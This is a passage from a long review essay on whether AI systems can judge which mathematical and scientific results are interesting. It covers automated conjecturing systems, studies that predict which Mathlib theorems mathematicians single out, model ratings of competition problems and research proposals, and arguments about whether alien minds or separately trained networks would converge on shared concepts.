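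This worked well as training. At one stage, the model attempted 2.5 million proofs of statements in an existing collection that it had not yet proved, and only 131 were correct. It learned almost nothing from the failures. By contrast, it could prove at least 47% of the conjectures it made up during training. It eventually proved 28.5% of the statements in the collection, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system.

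A dull conjecture can have just the right pass rate. Join ten unrelated easy facts with the word "and", and suppose that the model proves each one 80% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it proves all ten with probability

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

which is comfortably within the range. The pass rate also depends on the prover, so a deep theorem becomes worthless by this measure once the model has learned to prove it reliably.

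Besides using the pass rate, Dong and Ma gave the model a known theorem to start from, along with a lemma from its proof, and required the proof of the new conjecture to use that lemma. They also filtered conjectures for elegance. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), the conjectures still tended to cluster around a few topics despite varied starting points. The model had learned from human-written text and proofs, so the system already contained a good deal of human information before it proposed anything.

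An earlier system by Gabriel Poesia and colleagues, Minimo (2024), used much less human input. Its language model started with random settings and no training text, and learned to propose conjectures that were hard for it but still provable. People supplied the axioms for a few areas, such as arithmetic, and decided that the system should favor difficult conjectures. As Dong and Ma explain, Minimo worked in a simplified setting with a limited number of possible moves at each step, whereas proofs in Lean allow infinitely many. Of all these systems, Minimo comes closest to choosing questions without a human model of any kind. But it chose them as practice for its own prover, so the fact that it learned does not show that a mathematician would have wanted the theorems.

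Barkeshli and colleagues suggest tying the reward to a large class of problems instead. For example, one could reward a program for being able to solve any equation whose solutions must be whole numbers, or show that the equation is intrinsically hard. The program could then judge a new concept by whether it helped with these problems. A person would have to choose the class of problems only once, after which the program might invent a great deal of mathematics on its own. The reward would not depend on anyone's opinion of the results, though the choice of equations would reflect number theorists' interests.

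### A program that searches for its own measure

Minimo could not define anything new, as Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program can create definitions, make conjectures and try to prove or disprove them. FERMAT has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and it sends the conjectures to an automatic prover.

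The rules can build familiar concepts in a few steps. Suppose the program has the relation "x times z equals y". A rule that adds "there exists a z" turns it into "x divides y". Another rule counts the values of x that satisfy this, which gives the number of divisors of y. Requiring that number to be two gives the primes. But at every step, the program could apply many other rules to many other concepts, and most of the results are worthless.

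To guide the choices, Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write short Python programs that score each new concept. The programs could use features such as how many examples a concept has or the steps that built it. The researchers tested each program by letting it guide exploration for a minute at a time, then asked the language model to improve on the best. This evolutionary method is called FunSearch. Their version, EvoAbstract, also saves useful pieces of successful programs for reuse.

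An exploration earned one point for each item it reached on a list that the researchers had prepared. For number theory, the list had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a textbook, and for a finite field (a number system with only 27 elements) it had 67. The average scores were:

| Method of choosing | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Starting from a finite field |
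|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o, without evolution | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

HR's simple rule, which counts only the steps needed to build a concept, found about twice as many textbook items as random choice. Simplicity alone therefore predicts some of what textbook authors include. The evolved programs did much better when they started from arithmetic, where they reached powers and primes, though even the best average was only 13% of the list. They found few of the conjectures. The best programs also scored equality too highly, which produced many redundant statements. Saving pieces of programs helped only in the runs that started from arithmetic, and those runs varied so much that the small advantage may be luck.

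The features in the scoring programs were learned independently of what people select, which is how Gangloff describes this kind of measure as a whole. But the researchers chose among the programs using a reward that came from a textbook, so which programs survived depended on human judgment. In effect, the search trained a predictor of what a textbook would contain, using one yes-or-no answer for each concept. GPT-4o, which wrote the programs, had also learned from human text, but this seems to have helped little by itself. Without the evolutionary search, its programs did only slightly better on average than random choice, and worse than HR's rule.

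The finished scoring program is still interesting evidence because it is a short piece of code that can run without a textbook or a language model, and it uses only information about how concepts are built and connected. If a program evolved on number theory also found the important concepts of geometry, that would suggest it had captured a general pattern in mathematics. But the scores in the table come from the same lists the researchers used to choose the programs.

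### Questions from language models

Most conjecturing agents in 2026 rely on language models, which can draw on what they have learned about mathematicians' interests. *Moonshine* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes an agent that works on a conjecture over many rounds, keeps a research log and uses tools to check its work. In the paper's main example, the agent started from the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial functions of several complex variables. In one variable, a polynomial with a constant, nonzero derivative is a straight line, so another polynomial can undo it. According to the conjecture, something similar is true in any number of variables.

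Moonshine proposed a statement related to the Jacobian conjecture, rather than trying to prove or disprove the conjecture itself. The new statement, the Neural Jacobian Conjecture, concerns a special class of neural networks, and Moonshine looked for conditions under which it holds. This is more like a mathematician's choice of question than anything AM did, but the agent started from a problem that was already famous. Gangloff reports that the system also uses critic agents to assess research value, so a language model judges whether the research is interesting.

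Other systems use human judgment more openly. *MECA* (2026) turns broad research directions into precise conjectures. One of its tests is whether the agent can reach the conclusion of a published article it has not seen, so success means agreeing with what mathematicians chose to publish. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked an agent for a single new conjecture and used an AI reviewer that scores interest from 1 to 3. Its instructions define the lowest score as "few would care", so the reviewer must predict how experts would react.

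*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), which presents another conjecturing agent, cites a test that the mathematician Bryan Birch proposed for machine discoveries. Among other things, the test requires a discovery to be important enough to spark new research. No program can check this when it makes a conjecture, because the answer depends on what mathematicians do next.

*Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example of how much selection can go into a machine's new idea. A mathematician asked an early version of ChatGPT for an original concept in the theory of rings, which are number systems with addition and multiplication. ChatGPT first offered several standard concepts as its own, and produced something new only when the mathematician asked for a "fictional" one. The new concept was a type of finite ring in which the order of multiplication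 does not matter. For each prime p that divides the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0 in the ring, pⁿ must divide the number of elements with a multiplicative inverse. ChatGPT's first name for these rings already had another meaning in number theory, so the mathematician asked for a new one and got "n-cohesive".

The integers modulo 16, for example, form a 3-cohesive ring, because the only relevant prime is 2 and exactly 2³ elements, the eight odd numbers, have inverses. According to the post, ChatGPT repeatedly miscounted in its own examples, and the mathematician had to correct it and choose which examples to keep, but the concept could still make an undergraduate research project.

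How good the concept is remains open. For arithmetic modulo a power of a prime, pᵏ, the number of elements with inverses is

pᵏ⁻¹(p − 1),

and p does not divide p − 1. The ring is therefore n-cohesive exactly when n is less than k, so in this case the new definition only restates the size of the exponent. The mathematician expected much harder questions in more complicated number systems. ChatGPT had not mentioned those systems when it proposed the definition, and it had given no reason to think that the concept would be useful there.

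## How well machines predict what mathematicians and scientists value

Mathematicians leave many records of which results they care about. They name some theorems and put others on lists, but never mention most theorems again. A researcher can therefore have a program rank theorems and check how often its ranking agrees with these choices. Gangloff notes that no one had tested the measures used in most conjecturing programs, such as compression or proof length, in this way.

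### Three records of mathematicians' choices

Gangloff ran the test on 237,115 hand-written theorems in Mathlib, Lean's library, using three records of what people had singled out:

- **Marked:** contributors listed the theorem among the main results at the top of its file (3,205 theorems).
- **Listed:** the theorem is on one of four lists that accompany the library, such as a list of 100 famous theorems or an undergraduate curriculum (414 theorems).
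- **Named:** the documentation calls the theorem by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem (1,684 theorems).

The three groups barely overlap, so a pattern that appears in all of them is unlikely to come from one group's habits.

Gangloff then computed 15 features that are available as soon as someone has proved a theorem. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses and how unlikely its wording is under a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement and the number of areas of mathematics it draws on. One of the most useful is dependency height, the length of the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem. A theorem's score is a weighted sum of its features, with weights chosen to match people's selections. Gangloff tested each set of weights on files not used to choose them.

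The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a theorem marked by contributors scores higher than an unmarked one from the same subfield. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

| Basis for the ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
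| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 features and the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The 15 features together did better than any single measure. Adding information about later use changed their scores by at most 0.003, so most of what these features can predict is already visible when the proof is finished.

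A score of 0.783 still leaves much of the selection undone, because marked theorems are rare. Contributors marked about one theorem in 74, so picking one out takes log₂(74) ≈ 6.2 bits of selection. If the scores of marked and unmarked theorems follow bell curves of equal width, the highest-scoring tenth of the library would contain roughly 42% of the marked theorems. About one theorem in 18 in that tenth would be marked, or four times the rate expected by chance. That amounts to about two bits of selection, and the other four would have to come from another source.

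People have also done a great deal of selecting before the test begins. Even the unmarked theorems are ones that somebody thought worth adding to Mathlib, so they are unlikely to include anything like α ≤ n − ν + 17.

### What a well-read judge adds

The language model in the table is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Gangloff asked it to rate, from 0 to 9, how significant working mathematicians would consider each result, and removed the theorems' names so that it could not simply recognise them. The model was not trained on the Mathlib records, but its training data included a great deal of human writing about mathematics.

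Showing the model the proofs as well improved its ratings. On a sample of about 24,000 theorems, it then scored 0.761 for marked results (against 0.748 for the features), 0.820 for listed results (against 0.775) and 0.794 for named results (against 0.812). Only the model's lead on listed results is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Gangloff considered whether the model had memorized famous statements. If so, it should have done especially well on named theorems, and its lead should have disappeared on the undergraduate curriculum, but neither happened. Gangloff concludes that the model has learned the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. Measuring a theorem's statement and proof cannot fully replace this information about the mathematical community.

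A research agent has to judge results that nobody has judged yet, so Gangloff also tested whether earlier versions of Mathlib's lists could be used to predict later additions. With the lists from four dates in 2024 and 2025, the features scored between 0.80 and 0.85 at ranking later additions, and the language model scored between 0.85 and 0.89. But most of the additions were classical results that Mathlib had been slow to list, so the test mainly shows that these methods can predict what curators will add.

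A more demanding test used papers posted after the language model's release, so the model could not have memorized them. It had to pick out the results that authors stated in their introductions, and it scored 0.702, slightly better than on older papers.

### How much of the judgment is shared

To find out whether different groups value the same things, Gangloff fitted one common set of weights to all three records and compared it with weights fitted to each record separately. For marked theorems, the common weights score 0.758 and the separate weights 0.783. Since 0.5 is chance, the common weights keep

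(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.258 / 0.283 ≈ 91%

of the signal. They keep 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. The common weights favour theorems with long proofs relative to their statements, deep chains of earlier results and connections to several areas.

With these features, weights fitted to a single subfield did no better than weights fitted to all of them, which suggests that algebraists and probabilists want similar things from a theorem. Individual mathematicians do have their own tastes, but these differences are small next to the common pattern. Gangloff estimated the preferences of 500 prolific authors from the results they chose to state in their introductions, making a separate estimate from each half of an author's papers. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for random sets of papers from the author's field.

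The common weights also partly work on two other formal libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, which have different logics and communities. In Metamath, the common weights identified the 100 famous theorems almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). But both libraries use the same list of 100 theorems, which weakens this evidence. For Metamath results with names that do not come from a person, the common weights scored 0.416, worse than chance. Most of these results are elementary facts, such as the commutative law, that have names despite their short proofs.

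### Machine-made alternatives and new definitions

The features were much less useful for ordinary research papers. Across about 20,000 papers, features of the statement scored only 0.529 at finding the results that authors put in their introductions. Features of the proof scored 0.626 and the language model 0.669. Informal proofs leave many dependencies unstated, so some of the best features were missing. The comparison is also harder because the alternatives are other theorems that the same authors thought worth stating.

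The main definitions in a file were hard to identify even within Mathlib. The features scored 0.609 at this task, and the language model scored 0.549. A definition's later use was a better predictor, at 0.677, because people value a definition largely for the theorems it makes possible. Programs like AM and FERMAT can't rely on later use, because they have to decide whether to keep a new concept before they have proved anything with it.

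Both methods had difficulty distinguishing a theorem from its close variants. For 1,467 results that mathematicians had singled out, a language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial rewordings, and an automatic prover confirmed that they were true. Without features that used the surrounding text, the weighted sum ranked the original first in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for random guessing. The language-model judge did so in 34%. Adding the features that used the surrounding text raised the weighted sum's success to 55%, but this made the test less fair, because a human author had written that text to lead up to the original theorem.

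Gangloff then left one type of variant out of the fitting and tested the weights on that type. The weights ranked the original above a weaker version in 55% of pairs, little better than chance. So these features might easily fail to distinguish α ≤ n − ν from α ≤ n − ν + 17. Pastorek's filter for redundant bounds would remove the second. Generalisations are harder, because such a filter would always select the more general theorem, which mathematicians do not always prefer.

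### Whether the weighted sum is evidence for or against human models

Gangloff's results offer some support to both sides. Against the representation claim, a few measurements of a theorem did about as well as a large language model that had read far more about mathematicians. Even a program with no fitted weights at all could get a long way. Ranking theorems by dependency height alone scores 0.725 for marked results, which is

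(0.725 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 80%

of the signal that all 15 features provide. The corresponding figures are 65% for listed results and 63% for named ones. "Prefer theorems that rest on long chains of earlier results" is a rule that a program can follow without representing anybody's opinion.

The full set of weights came from human choices, so it counts as a simple model of human judgment, which supports the claim. Some of the features also contain human information. Listed and named theorems tend to have statements to which a general language model assigns high probability. Ranking theorems by this probability alone would score about 0.70 on both groups, perhaps because the model was trained on similar statements in textbooks. Dependency height also partly reflects human judgment. Mathlib contributors break a long argument into lemmas that build up to the result they care about, so their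 view of the main result helps determine which theorem is at the top of a chain.

The evidence therefore gives the least support to the strongest version of the claim, which requires an explicit model of minds, because the weighted sum captured much of what the groups had in common without one. The weaker versions have more support, because knowledge of the canon improved the predictions and nobody has shown that dependency height would work as well in a library that a program had organised on its own.

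### Ratings of competition problems

Gangloff's records include what people selected but not their reasons. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked people directly. They asked 63 crowdworkers with some college mathematics to rate problems from American school competitions from 0 to 100, and gave 12 language models the same task.

The researchers compared the average human rating of each problem with each model's average, using R², the share of the variation in one set of averages that the other accounts for. R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the model. When they split the crowdworkers randomly into two groups, the groups' averages agreed with an R² of 0.72, so the best models predicted average human ratings about as well as other people's ratings did. However, there were only 18 problems, and one of them was "What is 28 + 13?", which the researchers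 included as a deliberately dull check.

The models were worse at reproducing disagreement among people. Mishra and colleagues measured how far a model's ratings would have to move, on average, to match the spread of human ratings. The distance between two groups of people was 9.5 points. The closest model, the small Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points from the human ratings, and OpenAI's much more capable o3 was 21.9 points away. Pooling the answers of four models reduced the distance to 9.1.

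For the models designed for long reasoning, ratings of interest also closely tracked ratings of difficulty, with an R² of about 0.9 or higher, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual people. A program can estimate difficulty without human input, for instance by counting its own failed proofs. A model's interest ratings could therefore match people's fairly well even if the model represented very little of what people enjoy.

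At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, 48 competitors rated how important various reasons were for finding a problem interesting. Their answers covered the whole scale for every reason, while most models, asked 50 times each, used only one or two points on it. To explain why particular problems interested them, the competitors most often chose an elegant statement, an elegant solution or a solution that needed no advanced theorems.

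Models agreed less with people when machines wrote the problems. Three models wrote 90 competition problems, the researchers removed the invalid ones, and new crowdworkers rated a selection of the rest. The model that agreed best with these ratings had a correlation of only 0.34, which could have been chance. Gangloff's test with close variants had a similar result. In both studies, methods that worked on human-written mathematics did much worse on machine-made alternatives, which a research agent would have to judge.

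### Ideas and papers in the sciences

Outside mathematics, there is usually no formal proof to measure, and ratings depend more on the reader. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) had GPT-4 write proposals for collaborations between pairs of scientists. Some proposals started from concepts in a map built from 58 million papers, which links two concepts if they appear in the same title or abstract. More than 100 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting 4,451 proposals were, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.4 and the most common rating was 1, but about a quarter of the proposals received a 4 or 5.

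Gu and Krenn then tried to predict those high ratings. A small neural network used 25 features of the map, such as how many other concepts each concept connects to, but not the proposals. Its AUROC was 0.63. GPT-4o was given the proposals and titles of the group leader's recent papers, and scored 0.67 without any training on the ratings. The network was slightly better at the top of the list, where its top five proposals had high ratings 49% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-4o and about 24% for a random choice.

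Group leaders tended to prefer proposals closer to their own field. A system meant to interest a particular scientist therefore benefits from knowing something about that scientist, which somewhat supports modelling individual people. But interest in a proposal is not the same as its value. Gu and Krenn asked only whether an idea deserved further thought, and a scientist might well overlook an important idea from an unfamiliar field.

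Scientists' standards can also conflict. Gu and Krenn chose some pairs of concepts because another model predicted that papers combining them would attract many citations. Group leaders rated the resulting proposals slightly less interesting than those from random pairs (2.35 against 2.45), although the difference could be due to chance. Proposals built on heavily cited concepts had higher predicted citations and lower interest ratings. Training a machine to predict citations might therefore make its proposals less interesting to experts.

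Tong and colleagues trained their judge on citations for about 720,000 pairs of papers. Their most accurate model picked the more cited paper 83% of the time, up from 70% before training, and did equally well on papers published in 2025, after its training data ended. It also predicted with 88% accuracy which of two submissions to a machine-learning conference had better reviews. Training a version only on computer science also improved its predictions in mathematics and physics. GPT-5.4 Thinking, without this training, picked the more cited paper 82% of the time, so a large model may learn most of this ability from ordinary text.

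The results are less clear for the model that Tong and colleagues trained to propose ideas. Other language models chose its ideas over those of the original model 81.5% of the time. But when an ordinary language model replaced the citation-trained judge during training, the resulting ideas were still chosen 73% of the time, so much of the improvement apparently did not depend on learning from citations. Also, nobody carried out the proposed research.

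Judging proposals is harder for models when experienced researchers set the standard. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs that the researchers felt confident about, and estimated that another experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model beat chance by 10 percentage points, compared with an estimated 27 for experts.

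Some of this gap may come from a lack of information. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tested models on 300 papers from six disciplines. Structured tools raised four models' scores from roughly 20–33 to 47–52. Models also have trouble judging soundness. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals with reviewers' soundness scores, and *IdeaTaste* reports that models rated unsound ideas as sound.

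*IdeaTaste* studied what models propose when they can choose freely. Agents using six language models read the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which were then compared with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The proposals were much closer to the papers on problems and motivations than on concrete methods and plans.

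This suggests that the agents' main weakness was finding a promising way to solve a problem, and that they were better at knowing which problems people care about. Experts who reviewed the work without knowing its origin also saw the largest gap in the proposals' chances of success. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals with no counterpart among the human papers, so the models probably hadn't found good directions that people had missed. But the reviewers may have shared the preferences reflected in those papers.

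### Predicting approval and predicting worth

Any test that counts agreement with people as success can reward a model for sharing their mistakes. A model trained on citations in the 1770s would presumably have favoured papers about phlogiston, and it might have predicted chemists' opinions very accurately while being wrong about combustion. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) finds that models consistently prefer different research directions from those that a paper's authors recommend, but the disagreement alone cannot show which choices are right.

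Tong and colleagues' citation judge illustrates how work can win approval for reasons other than its worth. In one example, its reasoning about two papers covered their publication dates and "citation momentum" as well as their topics. These are sensible factors for predicting citations, but momentum does not make a paper true or useful. Gangloff makes a similar point about Mathlib's records. Famous authors get theorems named after them more easily, and a curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach.

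Predictions can also be tested against measured results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicts which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. After training on 6,000 pairs, a version of GPT-4.1 that could search the literature was right 77% of the time. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64% of the time and clearly beat human experts. Models without this training, including o3, did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models for the same kind of task, using public leaderboards to determine which idea did better.

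Those models were trained on a great deal of text about what researchers admire, but this did not help them predict what would work. Newer models may do better. Training on experimental results did help, and those results are information about the world, though people chose the benchmarks.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, also measure research taste without asking for anyone's approval. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed AI research problem, and a separate coding agent runs them. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing power counts as having twice the expert's taste. On this scale, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of research taste includes choosing interesting problems, but their test doesn't measure this because the model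 is given the problem.

A whole research community may be wrong about which problems are worth working on. The mathematician John von Neumann warned in 1947 that a field far from its empirical sources could break up into many insignificant branches. He thought that people with exceptionally good taste might prevent this. A machine trained on the field's recent choices would probably continue in the same direction. It could even make matters worse, because, as Mishra and colleagues point out, models' selections might influence what people later find interesting.

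In a comment on Peter Woit's blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, the mathematician Peter Shor proposed a sign of good taste that does not depend on approval, namely a theorem from one field turning out to be exactly the tool another field needs. He could think of almost no other sure sign that a line of research had been worthwhile. Gangloff's data on later use include the number of subfields that rely on a theorem, but later use predicted mathematicians' selections only weakly, perhaps partly because heavy use in Mathlib often reflects technical convenience.

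Another commenter, Eric Lehman, suggested that machines might eventually become better than people at recognising widely useful mathematics, because they can read far more of it. Gangloff tried something similar on a small scale, predicting how often 7,577 definitions that were in Mathlib in July 2024 would be used there in 2026. The best predictor was how often a definition was already used, and the definition's own features did not improve the prediction.

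## Whether a non-human intelligence would value the same discoveries

Mathematicians in different fields and formal libraries single out broadly similar theorems, but because they are all human, their agreement could come from the mathematics or from something people have in common. If any capable mind would value the same results, a research system could choose well without representing people in particular, and the representation claim would be false. Scientists and philosophers have mostly discussed this as a question about extraterrestrials. Researchers can now also compare the internal workings of neural networks that learned in different ways.

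### Why every searcher might meet the same ideas

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people could converse with cooperative aliens because both would think similarly. One of his reasons, which he called the sparseness principle, was that some useful ideas have no alternatives of similar simplicity, so anyone who searches through simple ideas will find those ideas and nothing quite like them.

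Minsky drew the principle partly from an experiment with Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. These machines are easy to list from the simplest upwards. By one common way of counting, there are 64 machines with two symbols and one internal state, 20,736 with two states and nearly 17 million with three. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow looked at the first few thousand machines on their own list. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, in effect, by making a string of symbols one longer, over and over.

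Minsky expected a searcher to find ordinary counting long before any alternative, because a machine that counted in some other way would need many more rules. He also tried altering arithmetic slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, subtracting 139 from both would give 0 = 6, so 4 + 5 would equal 3, and a sum could be smaller than either of the numbers added. Mathematicians have some use for such systems, but nobody could keep track of real objects with one. If the number 4 is left out instead, something else must equal 2 + 2, and adjusting every other number to fit produces ordinary arithmetic with different names.

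Minsky's other argument is that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets of features. A mind that treated every subset as equally important would never meet the same situation twice, so it could not learn from experience. Grouping the features into objects avoids this problem, and Minsky knew of no alternative that would evolve as easily.

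The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, explains shared concepts more by the structure of the physical world. To predict the pressure of a litre of air in a sealed jar an hour from now, one needs only the amount of gas, its volume and its temperature, because collisions among its roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules quickly scramble the other details. According to the hypothesis, most systems are like this in that only a small part of what happens inside them affects anything far away, and a wide range of minds would learn to summarise that part in similar ways. Temperature would then be a natural concept for any creature with limited memory that had to predict how gases behave.

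Both arguments are about which concepts a mind would acquire, but two minds could share a concept and still value different discoveries about it. For example, two minds that can count have endless true sums to choose from, and they might not find the same ones important. The economic argument comes closer to addressing what a mind would value, because it identifies ideas that would help almost any creature with limited resources.

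Which ideas are simple also depends on the programming language used in the search. Minsky cited Lenat's program AM as a case of evolutionary search reaching arithmetic, but AM was written in LISP, which made some mathematical ideas easy to reach. In theory, changing the language can lengthen the shortest description of an idea by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But the translator could be much longer than the tiny programs Minsky examined. Numbers turned up early in both LISP and Turing machines, which is some evidence for his view.

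Minsky called his arguments very weak. He expected his sparseness principle to fail for complicated ideas, because they can have all kinds of variations, and thought his reasoning might apply only to creatures still concerned with survival, communication and control of their surroundings. Much current research involves ideas far more complicated than counting. The theory behind Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, might have many alternatives of similar complexity that nobody has looked for.

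### Different bodies and different questions

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher doubted that creatures living under the same laws of nature would develop the same science. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he describes science as an interaction between nature and inquirers, so it also depends on the inquirers' bodies and societies. His 1987 work *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* rejects the argument that one world must lead to one science. He expects alien scientists to differ from human ones in how they formulate their findings, which subjects they concentrate on and what concepts they use. He still thinks human science can describe reality, though in characteristically human terms.

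The choice of subjects matters most for the selection argument. Robert Freitas's *Xenology* (1979) warns against assuming that every civilisation would come to physics through astronomy, as Europeans largely did. If Newton had started from geology, the laws of heat and diffusion might have come before those of motion and gravitation. In *Earth Philosophy*, the philosopher Colin McGinn imagines scientists on a planet made entirely of liquid or gas. Without solid objects, they might develop a different science, although its statements would be no less true. They would also have less use for Minsky's concept of an object, though they might still apply it to storms that last long enough to track.

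In *Do aliens do physics?*, the physicist Daniel Whiteson (2026) questions concepts that Minsky considered nearly indispensable. He suggests that aliens might understand time and causality differently, and might build technology without the theories people would expect to underlie it. In *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, he argues that if alien physics did differ from ours, human theories would be less objective and universal than people often believe.

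Freitas's example is about the order of discoveries, and two civilisations that began in different places could still find the same laws. Gravity acts on rocks as well as planets, so physics that began with geology would probably discover the law of gravity eventually. But a research system has to decide what to work on now, with a limited budget, and different civilisations would never converge on some of these choices. An alien biochemist could understand how a drug binds to a human protein and still have no reason to look for the drug. Rescher's argument is therefore much stronger for medicine than for arithmetic.

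Human limits may also affect which patterns scientists notice. In *A conversation with Claude*, the economics writer Noah Smith suggests that human science favours patterns simple enough to write down and teach. He expects AI systems to rediscover simple laws such as Newton's along the way, but also to exploit patterns too complex for anyone to understand. That would fit with Minsky's view that different minds agree on simple ideas but not on complicated ones. Smith doesn't say how useful the complex patterns would be or who would find them useful.

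### Whether separately trained networks become alike

A neural network turns each image or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Items the network treats as similar get similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of the world, even if one model learned from pictures and another from text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh's team tested this by checking whether different models place similar items close together.

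Suppose a vision model processes 1,000 photographs and a language model processes their captions. For each photograph, one list holds the ten other photographs that the vision model places closest to it, and a second holds the ten other captions that the language model places closest to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Unrelated models would score about 10/999, or 1%. If the lists shared two neighbours out of ten on average, the score would be 20%, far above chance but far from complete agreement.

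*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging to. Other researchers dispute how much convergence there is. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that making networks deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores even if they have learned nothing more in common. To correct for this, they compared each score with those they got after randomly shuffling which items corresponded, because any similarity that remains after shuffling cannot come from shared content.

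With this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. Representations from different kinds of models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. For example, two models might both place "violin" nearest to "viola", but one might put the words much closer together than the other. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

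Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the wider convergence. Each disputed score is the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. If the models have 24 and 32 layers, there are 768 pairs, and the best of 768 scores will be fairly high by chance even after shuffling. Correcting for chance can also hide a real trend, so Shi and colleagues regard overall convergence as an open question. They also find that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement separately trained models reliably reach.

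The answer also depends on what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify this. Under a loose standard, almost any two models can count as converging. For example, if two models each represent 1,000 images as lists of 4,000 numbers, weighted sums can nearly always turn one model's lists into the other's, whatever the models have learned.

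Similar representations need not lead to similar reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random settings scored 0.864. Much of the similarity therefore came from the models' shared design, and training made them less alike. Trained models were most similar in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Gröger and colleagues found this type of score unreliable, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But if models can represent a problem similarly and still reason about it differently, they could also differ over which problems are worth solving.

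*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that models may share accidental correlations rather than a representation of reality, and calls for tests of how models use their representations in particular tasks. Most existing tests use still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends these tests to models that predict the results of actions, which is closer to what an experimental scientist does.

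The most serious problem for the question about non-human minds is that these models learned from human data. People chose what to photograph and what to write about. Two models may both represent chairs because people own a lot of chairs. Even perfect agreement between such models would be weak evidence about a mind that had learned from something else.

### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, avoids much of this problem. It also learned chess without human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts inside its network. They took concepts from Stockfish, a chess program whose evaluation rules people had written, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player could be checkmated on the next move. For each concept,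 they used up to 100,000 positions from human games to find the weighted sum of a layer's outputs that best predicted it. They then tested the prediction on 30,000 other positions.

Many of the predictions were poor until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved rapidly. By step 128,000, AlphaZero's evaluations implied roughly the same relative piece values that chess books teach beginners. This agreement is better evidence for convergence than shared representations alone, because it concerns how much the program's evaluation depends on each piece. A forum post, *ASoT natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, connects these findings with the natural abstraction hypothesis, though chess is much smaller and more orderly than the world the hypothesis describes.

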